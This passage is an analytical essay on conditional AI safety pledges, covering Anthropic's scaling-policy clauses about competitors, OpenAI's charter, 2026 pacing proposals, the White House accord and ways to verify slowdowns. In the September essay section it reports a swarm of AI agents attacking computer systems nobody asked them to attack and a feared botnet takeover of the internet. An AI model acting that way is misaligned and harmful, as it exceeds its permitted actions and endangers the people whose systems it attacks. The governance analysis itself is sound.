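Google DeepMind was less specific in the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework. It recommended some safeguards for the whole industry, saying that they would do society little good unless all relevant developers used them, and warned that its own adoption might depend on whether others adopted them too. It did not say how many developers would have to act or what it would do in the meantime.

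Meta's condition is implicit. Under its Frontier AI Framework of February 2025, Meta would stop developing a model that reached the highest risk level, meaning that it would "uniquely enable" someone to carry out a catastrophic attack. But if a competitor had already released a model with the same ability, Meta could argue that its own model did not uniquely enable the attack, and so continue development without changing its policy.

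xAI took a different approach in August 2025 and set numerical limits for its own models. They should answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biological and chemical weapons, for example. A limit like this stays the same whatever competitors do, and outsiders with access to the model can test it. A company can still set a limit that is too loose.

### OpenAI's promise to assist a rival

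OpenAI made a far more generous conditional promise in its charter of April 2018, when it was still a non-profit. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building artificial general intelligence (AGI) first, OpenAI would stop competing with that project and start assisting it. By AGI it meant AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work. OpenAI made the promise because it worried that the final stage of AGI development would become a race with no time for safety. It would settle the details case by case, but suggested that a typical trigger might be a better-than-even chance of success within two years.

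A promise like this would remove much of the reason to cut corners on safety near the end of a race, because the company in second place would no longer be trying to overtake. It would also reward the leader for being careful, since a careless project would not qualify for help.

The clause is weak because OpenAI decides whether a rival qualifies. It would have to conclude that a competitor was both ahead and trustworthy, then explain to its investors why it was giving up the most valuable product in its industry. It could avoid this by judging the rival insufficiently "value-aligned", a term the charter does not define. The two-year estimate is also a forecast, and OpenAI and its rival could disagree about it.

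OpenAI has not announced that any project meets the condition, and the promise has had no visible effect on how it competes with Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Several leading researchers now expect AGI within a few years, so the timing part of the condition is much closer to being met than it was in 2018.

### What Anthropic promised before 2026

In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), Anthropic publicly promised not to build or release a model that could cause a catastrophe unless safeguards kept the risk acceptable. This promise implied that Anthropic would pause if its models became dangerous before its safeguards were ready, whether or not anyone else paused.

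According to Williams and Freund, however, even the first version of Anthropic's policy, from 2023, allowed the company to loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer being about to cause a global catastrophe that Anthropic's own AI could help prevent. The second version, from October 2024, widened this exception considerably. Anthropic might lower its safeguards if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent safeguards. It would then also press the US government to regulate.

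All of Anthropic's promises were therefore conditional in principle, but the condition was in a footnote. Williams and Freund think that many readers took the promise to pause as binding and that Anthropic failed to correct them. The readers' mistake was somewhat understandable, because a company gets more credit for a firm promise than for one with an exception.

### What changed in February 2026

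Version 3.0 of the policy separated what Anthropic would do by itself from what it thought the whole industry should do. Anthropic promised to maintain its existing safeguards and to publish a Risk Report on its models every three to six months. It also promised to publish a list of safety goals, which it described as public targets and not firm commitments. The more demanding measures, such as protecting model weights well enough to resist theft by the most capable states, became recommendations for the industry.

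Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on the new version, said its biggest change was the move away from implied promises to pause. Anthropic did not remove any safeguard it was already using.

Williams and Freund point out that the change also reversed the policy's starting point. Anthropic used to start from strong future safeguards, with an escape clause that let it weaken them if competitors did not adopt similar ones. It now starts from weaker safeguards, with matching clauses under which it will strengthen them if competitors do, or if it has a clear lead.

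As with Arvenia's pledge, the difference matters most when nobody can tell whether the condition has been met. If Anthropic cannot find out how well a rival protects its models, the escape clause would require it to keep its strong safeguards, while the matching clause lets it keep weaker ones. This uncertainty is normal because AI companies keep much of this information secret.

Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the change when it announced the new version. First, telling when a model had crossed a danger threshold had proved harder than expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but the tests didn't prove that the risk was high either. It supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were still ambiguous, and more powerful models had become available by the time such studies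 were complete.

The second reason was political. Anthropic had hoped that crossing a threshold would give it evidence to persuade governments and other companies to act. Instead, governments had come to prioritize AI competition and economic growth.

Anthropic's third reason was that a single company might be unable to meet the strictest requirements. It cited a report by the research organisation RAND, which found that no developer could yet achieve the highest level of security against the most capable states. Such protection would probably require help from national security agencies. Anthropic could have defined its future safeguards loosely enough to meet them easily, but thought this would defeat the policy's purpose.

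Williams and Freund add that the old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to recognise danger. Declaring that a model had crossed a threshold could have forced the company to adopt very expensive safeguards or stop work, which puts pressure on a company to conclude that its model falls just short. The new policy reduces this pressure because Anthropic can now admit that a risk is high without having to pause.

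### The three scenarios in Appendix A

Anthropic set out its promises about rivals in an appendix called "Commitments Related to Competitors". The latest version is in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the latest dated entry on the company's policy page in November was a risk report from August, so Anthropic does not appear to have issued a newer version by then.

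The appendix covers three scenarios:

1. **Anthropic is in the lead.** Anthropic has a "highly capable" model or is about to develop one, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon do the same. It will then require a strong argument that the risk of catastrophe is contained, and will delay development and release as needed until it has one. The promise ends if Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead.
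2. **All close competitors have strong safety measures.** Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with a highly capable model, or about to have one, can make a strong argument that the risk is contained. It will then match or exceed those competitors' overall level of protection, and will delay its own highly capable models as needed until it does.
3. **A competitor has a better measure.** Anthropic has strong evidence that a rival uses a significantly better safeguard, which Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost. It will make a significant effort to match the result, but will not necessarily delay anything.

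The second and third promises are matching clauses. The first promise depends on how far behind competitors are, not on how careful they are. It applies when Anthropic has the least to lose by waiting, and it has an escape clause, because Anthropic is released from the promise if a competitor catches up, even if the risk is still uncontained.

Anthropic uses the term "highly capable" for models that cross its threshold for automating AI research. A model would cross the threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The company would also consider the threshold crossed if it saw or expected AI progress at twice the normal rate, plausibly because AI was doing much of the research, and the trend seemed likely to accelerate further.

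In Anthropic's example of doubling the rate of progress, developers in a normal year use three times as much computing power as the year before and use it three times as efficiently, which makes a ninefold improvement. At double that rate, they would make two years' progress in one, an 81-fold improvement (9 × 9).

The three scenarios are worded as in version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, but Anthropic revised the threshold in July 2026 to clarify that it would not be crossed if AI tools only made up for a slowdown elsewhere. AI could then produce half of all progress without any model counting as "highly capable", as long as the overall pace stayed the same.

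In April 2026, Anthropic (2026) also added a statement, which it regarded as a clarification, that it remains free to pause in other circumstances. The current version adds that the company would "strongly consider" pausing to make its models safer. This is a statement of intent that a competitor cannot hold Anthropic to.

### A race between three companies

Consider three invented companies, Alder, Birch and Cedar. Alder has adopted Anthropic's appendix. It is about to finish a highly capable model and needs eight more months to contain the risks. Whether it has promised to wait depends on the other two:

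| Birch | Cedar | Has Alder promised to delay? |
|---|---|---|
| Two years behind | Two years behind | Yes, for the full eight months |
| Close, strong safety | Close, strong safety | Yes, until it matches them |
| Close, strong safety | Two years behind, careless | Probably, until it matches Birch |
| Close, strong safety | Close, careless | No |
| Close, strong safety | Close, safety unknown | No |

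In the fourth row, Alder isn't in the lead, because Birch and Cedar will soon have similar models. The second scenario doesn't apply either, because it requires *all* close competitors to have strong safety, and Cedar does not. If Birch has a better safeguard that costs no more than Alder's, Alder must try to match it, but can decide for itself whether to release its model in the meantime.

Whether Alder must wait therefore depends on the least careful of its close competitors, much as one reluctant country can keep every country's commitment low under the lowest-number rule. Birch could spend heavily on safety without obliging Alder to wait. Adding a fourth careful company would not help either. The more companies are near the lead, the more likely at least one is careless or too secretive to judge.

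Small changes in the facts can also stop a promise from applying. If Birch and Cedar were five months behind instead of two years, Alder would have to decide whether five months counts as "soon". If it did, the first scenario would not apply. If it did not, Alder would wait only while its lead remained significant, and might then release the model with at least three months of safety work unfinished. Anthropic doesn't define "soon" or "significant", or name the companies it counts as competitors.

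If all three companies adopt the same appendix and already have strong safety, each must keep up with the others. If none has strong safety, the second scenario applies to none of them, and all three can go ahead without breaking a promise. Similarly, two countries that each promise a larger emissions cut if the other makes one can end up with neither making it.

Alder could escape this trap by promising to match Birch whatever Cedar does. It would risk only the customers and researchers it might lose to Cedar while it waited. Birch would also gain more from its safety work, since it would know that Alder, its closest careful rival, had to follow. Whether Alder could accept that risk depends on how large Cedar is and how quickly Cedar could use the extra time.

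Anthropic's version gives careful companies a reason to publish evidence that their systems are safe. If Cedar improved its safety and published convincing evidence, Alder would have to delay until it reached the same standard. Anthropic says it hopes such promises could help prevent a "race to the bottom", provided that developers invest in demonstrations others can understand. But Cedar would have to pay for the improvement first, then trust Alder to admit that the evidence was strong enough.

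Cooperation could also reduce the security each company needs. Anthropic recommends that, at the highest threshold, companies protect their models from the strongest attackers that no credible safety regime covers. If all the leading developers joined such a regime, they would not have to protect their model weights from each other. Part of the cost of safety would fall as more companies joined, which makes a joint agreement more attractive than separate promises.

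### Who decides whether a scenario applies

Anthropic itself decides whether a scenario applies. The appendix acknowledges that Anthropic will often lack the information to determine this and will have to use its best judgement. Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, approve each Risk Report and the plans that follow from it. The officer also makes judgement calls about what the policy means.

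Anthropic must follow a stricter procedure if a major part of its case for going ahead with a risky model is that other companies' models already make the world dangerous. Both the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to look after Anthropic's public mission, must then approve the report. The company must also explain how its models and safeguards compare with its competitors' and what it has done to encourage regulation. These requirements make it somewhat harder to rely on the reasoning behind the old escape clause.

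The board and the trust are still part of Anthropic. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, examined the document that Anthropic filed in October 2026 before selling shares to the public. He concluded in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, which looks to him like a body for good corporate governance rather than AI safety. The board can also change the whole policy after consulting the trust.

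Even the half of the trigger that concerns Anthropic's own models proved hard to judge in late 2026. In August the company reported that AI progress had sped up by less than a factor of two, which would leave it below the threshold. It gave METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, access to private data. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models in use in July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Zinner reports that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from Anthropic's private figures, and that most of the researchers involved at both organisations still leaned towards thinking the threshold had not been crossed by then.

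On 10 November, Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones. A day earlier, it had published an assessment, which it called uncertain, that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold. The two statements can both be true because the assessment covered only that model, while the statement to investors was about where the company's research is heading.

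This may have met the first part of the trigger for the "in the lead" scenario, which also covers models that Anthropic will "imminently" develop. The filing gave no date for the future models, and Anthropic was still evaluating what meeting the threshold implied. Anthropic would also have needed clear evidence that no competitor was close behind, which would have been hard to get while OpenAI and Google were releasing models of similar strength. The promise to wait therefore probably did not apply.

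Outsiders have little chance of checking such a conclusion. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) notes that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, because it said the evidence could help other developers move faster. This is a reasonable commercial concern and possibly a safety concern. But it means that competition gives companies good reason to withhold the kind of evidence that rivals with matching clauses would need to know whether they must do anything in return.

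### The case for dropping the promise to pause

Anthropic mainly argues that if it stopped while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. It says it would also lose its ability to do safety research on the most advanced models and its influence over the industry.

The argument that one company's pause would make the world more dangerous is right only if the pause increases the risk from other companies by more than it removes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that three companies, Alder, Birch and Cedar, add 2, 2 and 6 percentage points to the risk of a catastrophe, for a total of 10. If Alder pauses and nothing else changes, the total falls to 8. If Alder's customers and investors move to Cedar, which then hurries, Cedar's share might rise to 7. The total would then be 9, which is still lower than before the pause.

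Anthropic gives no such estimate, and a good one may be impossible to make. Anthropic's claim is more plausible if the company that pauses is small or easily replaced, and if its safety research would have protected other companies' models too. The claim is less plausible if the company is a leader whose advances help its rivals catch up.

Some supporters of a unilateral pause hope it would raise the alarm and persuade governments to act. Defenders of the new policy doubt this. They argue that while the evidence of danger remains ambiguous, a company that stopped might only look alarmist, and some competitors would see an opportunity to overtake it. They also argue that the leading company is the most credible one to propose that everyone stop racing, and that a company that had already stopped would gradually lose its lead.

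Williams and Freund defend the change on grounds of honesty. As they see it, Anthropic could have kept its promise and paused, kept the promise and later used its escape clause, or dropped the promise and explained why. They prefer the third option because a company planning to use an escape clause would be tempted to argue that it was adding little to the existing risk, even if that was untrue. They already doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, so they think less was lost than some critics do.

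Anthropic also hopes to influence other companies by example, which its chief executive, Dario Amodei, calls a "race to the top". In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes asking new employees to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's responsible practices had attracted them. Those companies then tend to become more interested in the practice. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar safety policies within months of Anthropic's first one, which is some evidence of this kind of influence. But writing a policy costs much less than delaying a product, so this does not show that competitors would copy a pause.

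### The case against the change

Many other AI companies modelled their safety policies on Anthropic's, and Williams and Freund worry that some will now weaken their promises as Anthropic did, but without adding the Risk Reports and public goals it introduced in exchange. A company that already wanted to do less can use even an honest explanation for weakening a policy as an excuse.

Critics also object that Anthropic gave up its promise just as it was about to become hard to keep. In its policy, Anthropic acknowledges that the situation it feared, in which one developer pauses while others race ahead, "has not yet arisen". It therefore changed the policy because it expected to face a careless rival, rather than using its escape clause in response to an actual one. To use that clause, Anthropic would have had to identify another developer that had crossed a threshold, or was about to, without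 equivalent safeguards. The new policy does not oblige it to delay on its rivals' account unless it establishes that they are safe.

The change also made some people trust Anthropic less. Williams and Freund note complaints that the old promise had looked firmer than it was, and acknowledge that people might now doubt the new promises too. They largely agree with Anthropic's reasons for the change, but think that regaining trust depends on whether the company follows through on the new policy.

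Anthropic's filing for investors lends some support to the charge that its commercial interests conflict with waiting. According to Mowshowitz, the company's core plan is to have AI improve AI, and it warns that it will lose to its rivals otherwise. Mowshowitz adds that, apart from giving outside evaluators access, the company is not offering to slow down unless the rest of the industry does too. The people who decide whether competitors are close enough to make waiting unnecessary therefore run a business that depends on going ahead. They may judge honestly, but they will tend to decide ambiguous cases that way.

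Williams and Freund argue that Anthropic could have promised more without giving up much, whatever its rivals did. For example, it could have set a minimum budget for safety work or required the board to approve every model above a certain level of ability. They also think that Anthropic, by its own reasoning, should lobby harder. Karnofsky has acknowledged that sufficient regulation doesn't look likely, but a company that drops its own promise because only rules for everyone can solve the problem should push hard for those rules.

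A company can weaken its promises and still act cautiously. Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that, at the end of November, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety measures could keep up. Amodei presented the company's latest steps as voluntary and unilateral. Such a pause can reduce risk while it lasts. But Anthropic had not promised it in return for anything, so a competitor deciding in advance whether to spend more on safety could not have counted on it.

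## Offers to slow AI development if others do

Anthropic's clauses about competitors cover only what it would do with its own models. During 2026, politicians and the heads and employees of AI companies also discussed whether all the leading developers should slow down together. Companies promised unconditionally to let outsiders inspect parts of their work, but most offers to slow down depended on what rivals, governments or China did.

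### From the June call to the September essay

In June, Anthropic called for an option to slow or pause AI development. This is weaker than a pledge because nobody has to use the option. But companies would need something like it before they could make useful conditional pledges, because a promise to slow down together has little value unless others can tell which companies have slowed.

On 28 July, employees of the leading AI companies published "Pacing the Frontier", a statement with a similar aim. It had 1,134 signatories on the first day, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (SiliconANGLE, *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development*, 2026). The signatories asked the US government to help build tools for slowing AI development in case that became necessary (Nolan, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*,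 2026).

The signatories accepted that no company could risk slowing down alone, and Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compared their position to the prisoner's dilemma. They promised nothing on behalf of their employers. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told reporters the next day that he had discussed the "need" to slow down with White House officials and that OpenAI had helped word the statement.

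On 12 September, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, giving two reasons for slowing the improvement of AI models. AI had begun to speed up the building of its own successors, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable but equally misaligned swarm could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

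Amodei uses "pacing" to mean giving companies enough time to make their models safe and outside evaluators enough time to confirm it. Training would continue. He thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical abilities could greatly reduce the risk. He considers the 2023 calls for a pause premature, because the models of that time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of later ones.

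His plan has three steps, which companies and governments need not take strictly in order:

1. **Embedded evaluators.** Each leading company gives a team of outsiders, such as METR, lasting access similar to an employee's. They check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and examine how it trains its models.
2. **Coordination among democracies.** Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
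3. **Global coordination.** The United States and other democracies try to reach an understanding with authoritarian governments, as far as they can verify compliance.

Anthropic committed to taking the first step whatever its rivals did, and asked governments to require the same of other companies. The second step requires the participation of the rest of the industry, as well as the government's support because some forms of coordination are legally difficult. The third step requires China's participation.

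Parekh (2026) reports in *‘All Together Now’ in AI. Anthropic, OpenAI & Elon’s ‘Blip 3.0’* that the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind had publicly agreed by that night. Two days earlier, Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, had spoken against slowing down.

Altman and Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX owns xAI, could reply favourably without giving up much. Altman later said that OpenAI would delay its sale of shares to the public until it could "make confident safety decisions". That is a real concession, but a company can postpone a share sale and still develop models as fast as before. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, also notes that OpenAI was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors at the same time.

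### The White House accord

On 29 September, President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. The accord is named after the term that Trump has told federal agencies to use instead of "artificial intelligence".

*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of control. A company monitors its models' abilities and alignment during training and use. An internal team checks that this monitoring works, and an outside auditor or evaluator checks it again. An independent board committee receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards.

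None of the commitments in Mascellino's account depends on what a rival or another country does. The signatories accepted that Congress might turn the measures into law, but committed to them regardless. The companies signed together, so there was some of what Keohane and Oppenheimer call negotiation reciprocity. But if one company later skips its audit, the other five are still committed to theirs. Mascellino also mentions no limit on how fast companies may develop AI, so a company could meet all four requirements without slowing development.

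Trump called the accord "morally binding" and wanted the companies to regulate themselves. Amodei told reporters it was only "a start". David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, treated it as proof that the companies were accepting responsibility for safety.

The accord had no deadlines until early December, when the White House published those listed in Stan (2026), *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire its auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum standards for those controls and "aim" to convene its board committee. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, so outsiders will know fairly soon whether a company has hired an auditor but may not learn what the auditor found until much later, if ever.

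### Amodei's second essay

In November, Amodei shifted his emphasis from agreements between companies to legislation. He proposed that the United States require five things of companies: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to keep AI from taking over its own development entirely, and pacing of the most advanced models. He repeated that he considers stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

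Legislation would remove much of the need for conditional pledges between American companies. If a law binds every developer, none has to guess whether its rivals will keep their word. Amodei wants such a law to set a minimum, so that states can go further in most areas. He also wants companies to remain liable for harm even when they comply. Mowshowitz agrees with both points in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026).

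Anthropic took voluntary measures without waiting for Congress. Its embedded evaluators had started work by November, and Amodei described other measures as first steps towards the five principles.

| Proposal | Promised outright | Still depends on others |
|---|---|---|
| Staff statement, July | Nothing by the companies | US government helps build tools for slowing down |
| Amodei's first step, September | Embedded evaluators at Anthropic | Governments require them elsewhere |
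| Amodei's second step | – | Rivals agree, with government help |
| Amodei's third step | – | The United States and China agree |
| White House accord, September | Controls, audits and board oversight at six companies | Any later law |
| Amodei's five principles, November | First voluntary steps by Anthropic | Congress passes a law |

The middle column lists promises that would make it easier to see what companies are doing, and the right-hand column lists proposals that would slow the whole industry.

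### What Washington and Beijing have offered

Neither government appears to have offered to slow AI development if the other does. Parekh summarized both governments' reactions to Amodei's first essay as "pass".

The US government has mostly asked its companies to cooperate. On 2 June, Trump signed an executive order asking them to give the government early access to new models. According to Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026), he had cut the voluntary review period from 90 days to 30. But the government can act more forcefully. Parekh recalls that in June it took Anthropic's best models off the market for twenty days and then restricted access to OpenAI's.

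China has supported international cooperation on AI in general terms. It signed the Bletchley Declaration on AI risks in 2023 and proposed a world organisation for AI cooperation in 2025. It did not commit in either case to develop AI more slowly, or name anything the United States could do to bring that about.

The two governments did announce one joint measure in September 2026, during a Chinese state visit to Washington, a hotline for reporting AI incidents. The hotline could prevent a panic if, for example, an escaped AI agent from one country attacked computers in the other. It could also support a later agreement by letting a government ask about a suspected violation. But it does not limit what either country may build, and governments still have to choose to use it.

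In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi both affirmed that humans, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons, which is a modest precedent for going further. Neither side had to trust the other much, because each had its own reasons to keep its weapons under human control. An agreement to slow AI development would be harder, since each side could gain by cheating.

How much a country could gain by cheating depends on the size of the other side's lead and how quickly the other side notices. Suppose the United States is six months ahead and both countries agree to halve their speed, but China secretly continues at full speed. China gains half a month on the United States every month, so it would catch up in a year. If inspectors discover the cheating after four months, the United States is still four months ahead, but it would be only two months ahead if it had stopped completely.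 A slowdown is therefore less risky than a full stop, and a country with a longer lead can accept slower inspection.

The same arithmetic gives China a reason to hesitate. If both countries keep to the agreement, China stays just as far behind in ability and now needs twelve months to reach the current American level. Amodei hopes that pacing would preserve the American lead, and he supports both talks with China and continued export controls on advanced chips. Anthropic has argued separately that democracies must lead in AI and should not squander their advantage in computing power.

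China may see this as an offer to make its rival's lead permanent. In the laboratory test of conditional leadership described earlier, followers responded to a leader's promise only when the leader did not take too much of the gain. An offer China might accept would probably have to include something else it wants, such as some access to chips or to the benefits of American models. The export controls are among the few things the United States could trade, but their supporters see them as protection in case China refuses or cheats. Mowshowitz, for example, agrees with Amodei that the United States has other ways to restrain China and enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions.

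### Waiting for the others or pausing first

People who favour a slowdown disagree about whether a company should pause before its rivals do. Many want companies to pause only if their rivals join and the pause can be verified. Geoffrey Irving, a safety researcher who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, proposes instead that one company pause first and resume if nobody follows. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, argues against pausing alone in his essay "Against SURA".

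A company that stops alone may lose customers, researchers and influence to a more careless one. A contributor to the debate around *AI pause will likely backfire*, on the Effective Altruism Forum, thinks a halt by one company or country would not be credible without assurances and would be unlikely to end the race. The contributor also warns that progress may partly catch up after a temporary pause, delaying powerful AI but shortening the most dangerous period. That could happen if companies kept buying chips during the pause and then used them all at once. The warning applies to joint pauses too, unless people use the time to put better safeguards in place.

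Supporters of a joint pause also complain that opponents argue as if the pause would be unilateral. In Alexander's dialogue *Every Debate On Pausing AI*, the supporter keeps explaining that China would have to pause as well, and the opponent keeps objecting that China would race ahead. The supporter would rather discuss the real risks that China might refuse, or might agree and then cheat.

Whether a company would join a pause depends on how much it fears the technology. The table shows how Alder, one of the invented companies from earlier, might rate four outcomes if Birch were its only rival. Higher numbers are better for Alder.

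| | Both slow | Only Birch slows | Both race | Only Alder slows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alder mostly wants to win | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Alder also fears winning a race | 4 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

In the first row, Alder does better by racing, whatever Birch does. This is a prisoner's dilemma, so Alder will slow down only if something penalises it for racing. The second row is an assurance game, in which Alder would rather slow down as long as Birch does. With these numbers, Alder should slow down if it thinks Birch is more likely than not to do so.

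If the companies are in an assurance game, one of them could end the deadlock by pausing first. Once Alder pauses publicly, Birch no longer has to guess what Alder would do, and it does best by pausing too. Public support for pacing from Altman, Musk and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis is consistent with this, but a company that mostly wanted to win would also praise a slowdown that it hoped others would carry out. An actual pause would help distinguish companies that would reciprocate from those that mostly want to win.

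Irving also points out that a conditional promise requires companies to act on ambiguous evidence. Suppose Alder has promised to slow down if Birch does, and Birch releases nothing for four months. Birch may have slowed down, but it may also have a new model that failed its tests or one that it is using in secret. Alder has a strong commercial reason to decide that the condition has not yet been met. A company that pauses first does not need to work out whether its rival has slowed down.

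A developer that pauses first must still decide later whether anyone has followed, but by then it has already stopped, and it can set a simple test. For example, Alder could announce that it will resume after two months unless at least one named rival has publicly paused and let in an outside evaluator. Rivals that want the pause to last then have a reason to provide clear evidence.

A lone pause can do harm if nobody follows. Whether it is better than a conditional offer depends on how likely each is to bring about a joint slowdown and how much harm a failed pause would do, as some invented numbers illustrate. Suppose a joint slowdown would cut the risk of a catastrophe from 10 to 6 per cent, a gain of 4 percentage points. A conditional offer leaves the risk unchanged if rivals ignore it, but has only a 5 per cent chance of bringing about the slowdown, so it lowers the risk by an average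 of 0.2 points. A lone pause that fails raises the risk by 0.2 points because a careless rival gets ahead. The lone pause then needs a chance of success of just under 10 per cent to match the conditional offer. If a failed pause would instead raise the risk by a full point, it needs a 24 per cent chance.

Nobody has good estimates of these figures. Irving's case is stronger if a dramatic step by a leading company would greatly change opinion in Washington and at rival companies, and Alexander's is stronger if rivals would quietly take its customers. A short pause limits the damage if it fails, but it is easier for rivals to wait out. Two months may not be long enough for a board to change its strategy, let alone for two governments to reach an agreement.

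Anthropic's decision to hold back new models in November is at most a partial test of offers to slow down if others do. Halting general releases does not by itself stop a company from training models or using them in its own research, so rivals that did the same might also continue much of the work that worries Amodei most.

### Objections to pacing by companies, and to any slowdown

Some critics accept that AI development is too fast but reject the idea that companies should decide how to slow it. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the dangers worse. But Anthropic was leading the race when Amodei proposed slowing it, and was preparing to sell shares to the public. Karpf doubts that anyone in that position can reliably separate moral concern from self-interest.

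A general slowdown might suit the leading company, because it would have longer to profit from its best model before competitors matched it. That doesn't make the proposal wrong, since a leader's sincere proposal would have the same effect, but it is a reason for someone other than the leader to set the limits. Gottheimer (2026), a Democratic congressman, reached a similar conclusion in *Gottheimer Supports “Pacing the Frontier” Petition, Future of Responsible AI Innovation*, where he backed the July statement and called for mandatory rules. By then, more than 1,300 employees had signed the statement.

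Mowshowitz objects that Amodei's "race to the top" also encourages others to race towards superintelligence. He considers even Anthropic's standards badly inadequate. On this view, the industry could fully match Anthropic's practices and still be unsafe.

Others think voluntary measures are roughly enough, or at least a good beginning. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, Londono (2026) in many ways welcomes the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" released by the White House and leading companies as a path towards self-regulation, but notes that it leaves other questions open. Trump has promised not to "stifle" the technology.

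The best argument against any slowdown is that people will die if it delays cures they need, and Amodei makes part of this argument himself. He expects AI to help cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years, and his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later. He argues that a delay is still worthwhile if it greatly lowers the chance of a much larger disaster. Someone who thinks that chance is already tiny, or that companies would waste the extra time, can reasonably disagree.

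### How to check whether a company has slowed down

Martin and Kelly (2026) argue in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* that governments can limit the development of advanced AI in ways that outsiders can verify and audit. Some limits are easier for inspectors to check than others.

Embedded evaluators are the most promising way to see inside a company. They could read training logs, attend meetings and notice when a model that the company has not announced is already doing research. Companies with matching clauses don't want to show their rivals how they work, and embedded evaluators could solve that problem too. If the same evaluators worked at Alder, Birch and Cedar, they could report each quarter only whether each company had stayed within an agreed limit. Alder would learn that Birch had slowed down without learning Birch's methods.

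Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) objects that banks listen to supervisors because a government can punish them, whereas METR has no such power. A conditional agreement could attach a consequence to METR's findings, for example by releasing Alder from a shared limit if METR reported that Birch had broken it. That would hurt Birch by giving it a faster competitor, but it would also restart the race that everyone wanted to avoid. A country that cancels its emissions cuts to punish a neighbour similarly harms itself.

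The auditors required by the White House accord are less useful for judging whether the condition of a pledge has been met. They report to a committee of the company's own board, so Alder might not see what Birch's auditor had found. The companies could agree to publish a short verdict, but they would first have to use the same standard.

The government might act as a go-between for AI companies, since it reviews models from several of them. In August it gathered the main developers at the White House to clear up confusion about these reviews, but Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*, reports that the resulting rules are secret. In September, advocacy groups asked Trump to publish them (*Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026). Keeping a model's weaknesses secret makes sense because attackers could exploit them, but keeping the rules secret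 is harder to defend. A company cannot sensibly tie its own pace to whether a rival passes a test if the company doesn't know what the test contains.

Inspectors checking an agreement with China would probably have to start with computing power. Chinese companies are unlikely to admit American evaluators, but developers train their largest models in data centres that use thousands of specialised chips and a great deal of electricity. Governments can look for these buildings with satellites. They can also track many of the chips because very few companies make them, though smuggling makes this harder. As introduced in 2025, the Chip Security Act, one of the bills that Mowshowitz and Amodei support, would require exported AI chips to have a way of verifying their location. No international body yet inspects data centres to check compliance with limits on AI.

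Even a perfect count of chips would not measure progress, because developers also become more efficient. In Anthropic's example of a normal year, described earlier, developers triple both their computing power and their efficiency. If an agreement froze computing power, efficiency would still triple each year, so a normal year's progress would take two years. To stop progress, developers would have to cut computing power by two thirds every year.

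Inspectors would also have to know what the chips are doing. The supporter in Alexander's dialogue suggests that companies could stop training new models but keep running existing ones for customers, which would make a pause much cheaper. But companies now use existing models for part of the research on new ones, and the same chips can switch between answering customers' questions and testing ideas for a successor. A pause that allowed unlimited use inside AI companies could leave much of the acceleration in place.

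| Method | What existed by early December 2026 | What could stay hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators | Working at Anthropic | Evidence that the company asks them not to publish |
| External audits | Due to be arranged at six companies by 31 December | Findings sent only to the board |
| Government reviews | Voluntary early access for the US government | The rules and results |
| Incident reports | A US–China hotline, announced in September | Incidents that a government does not report |
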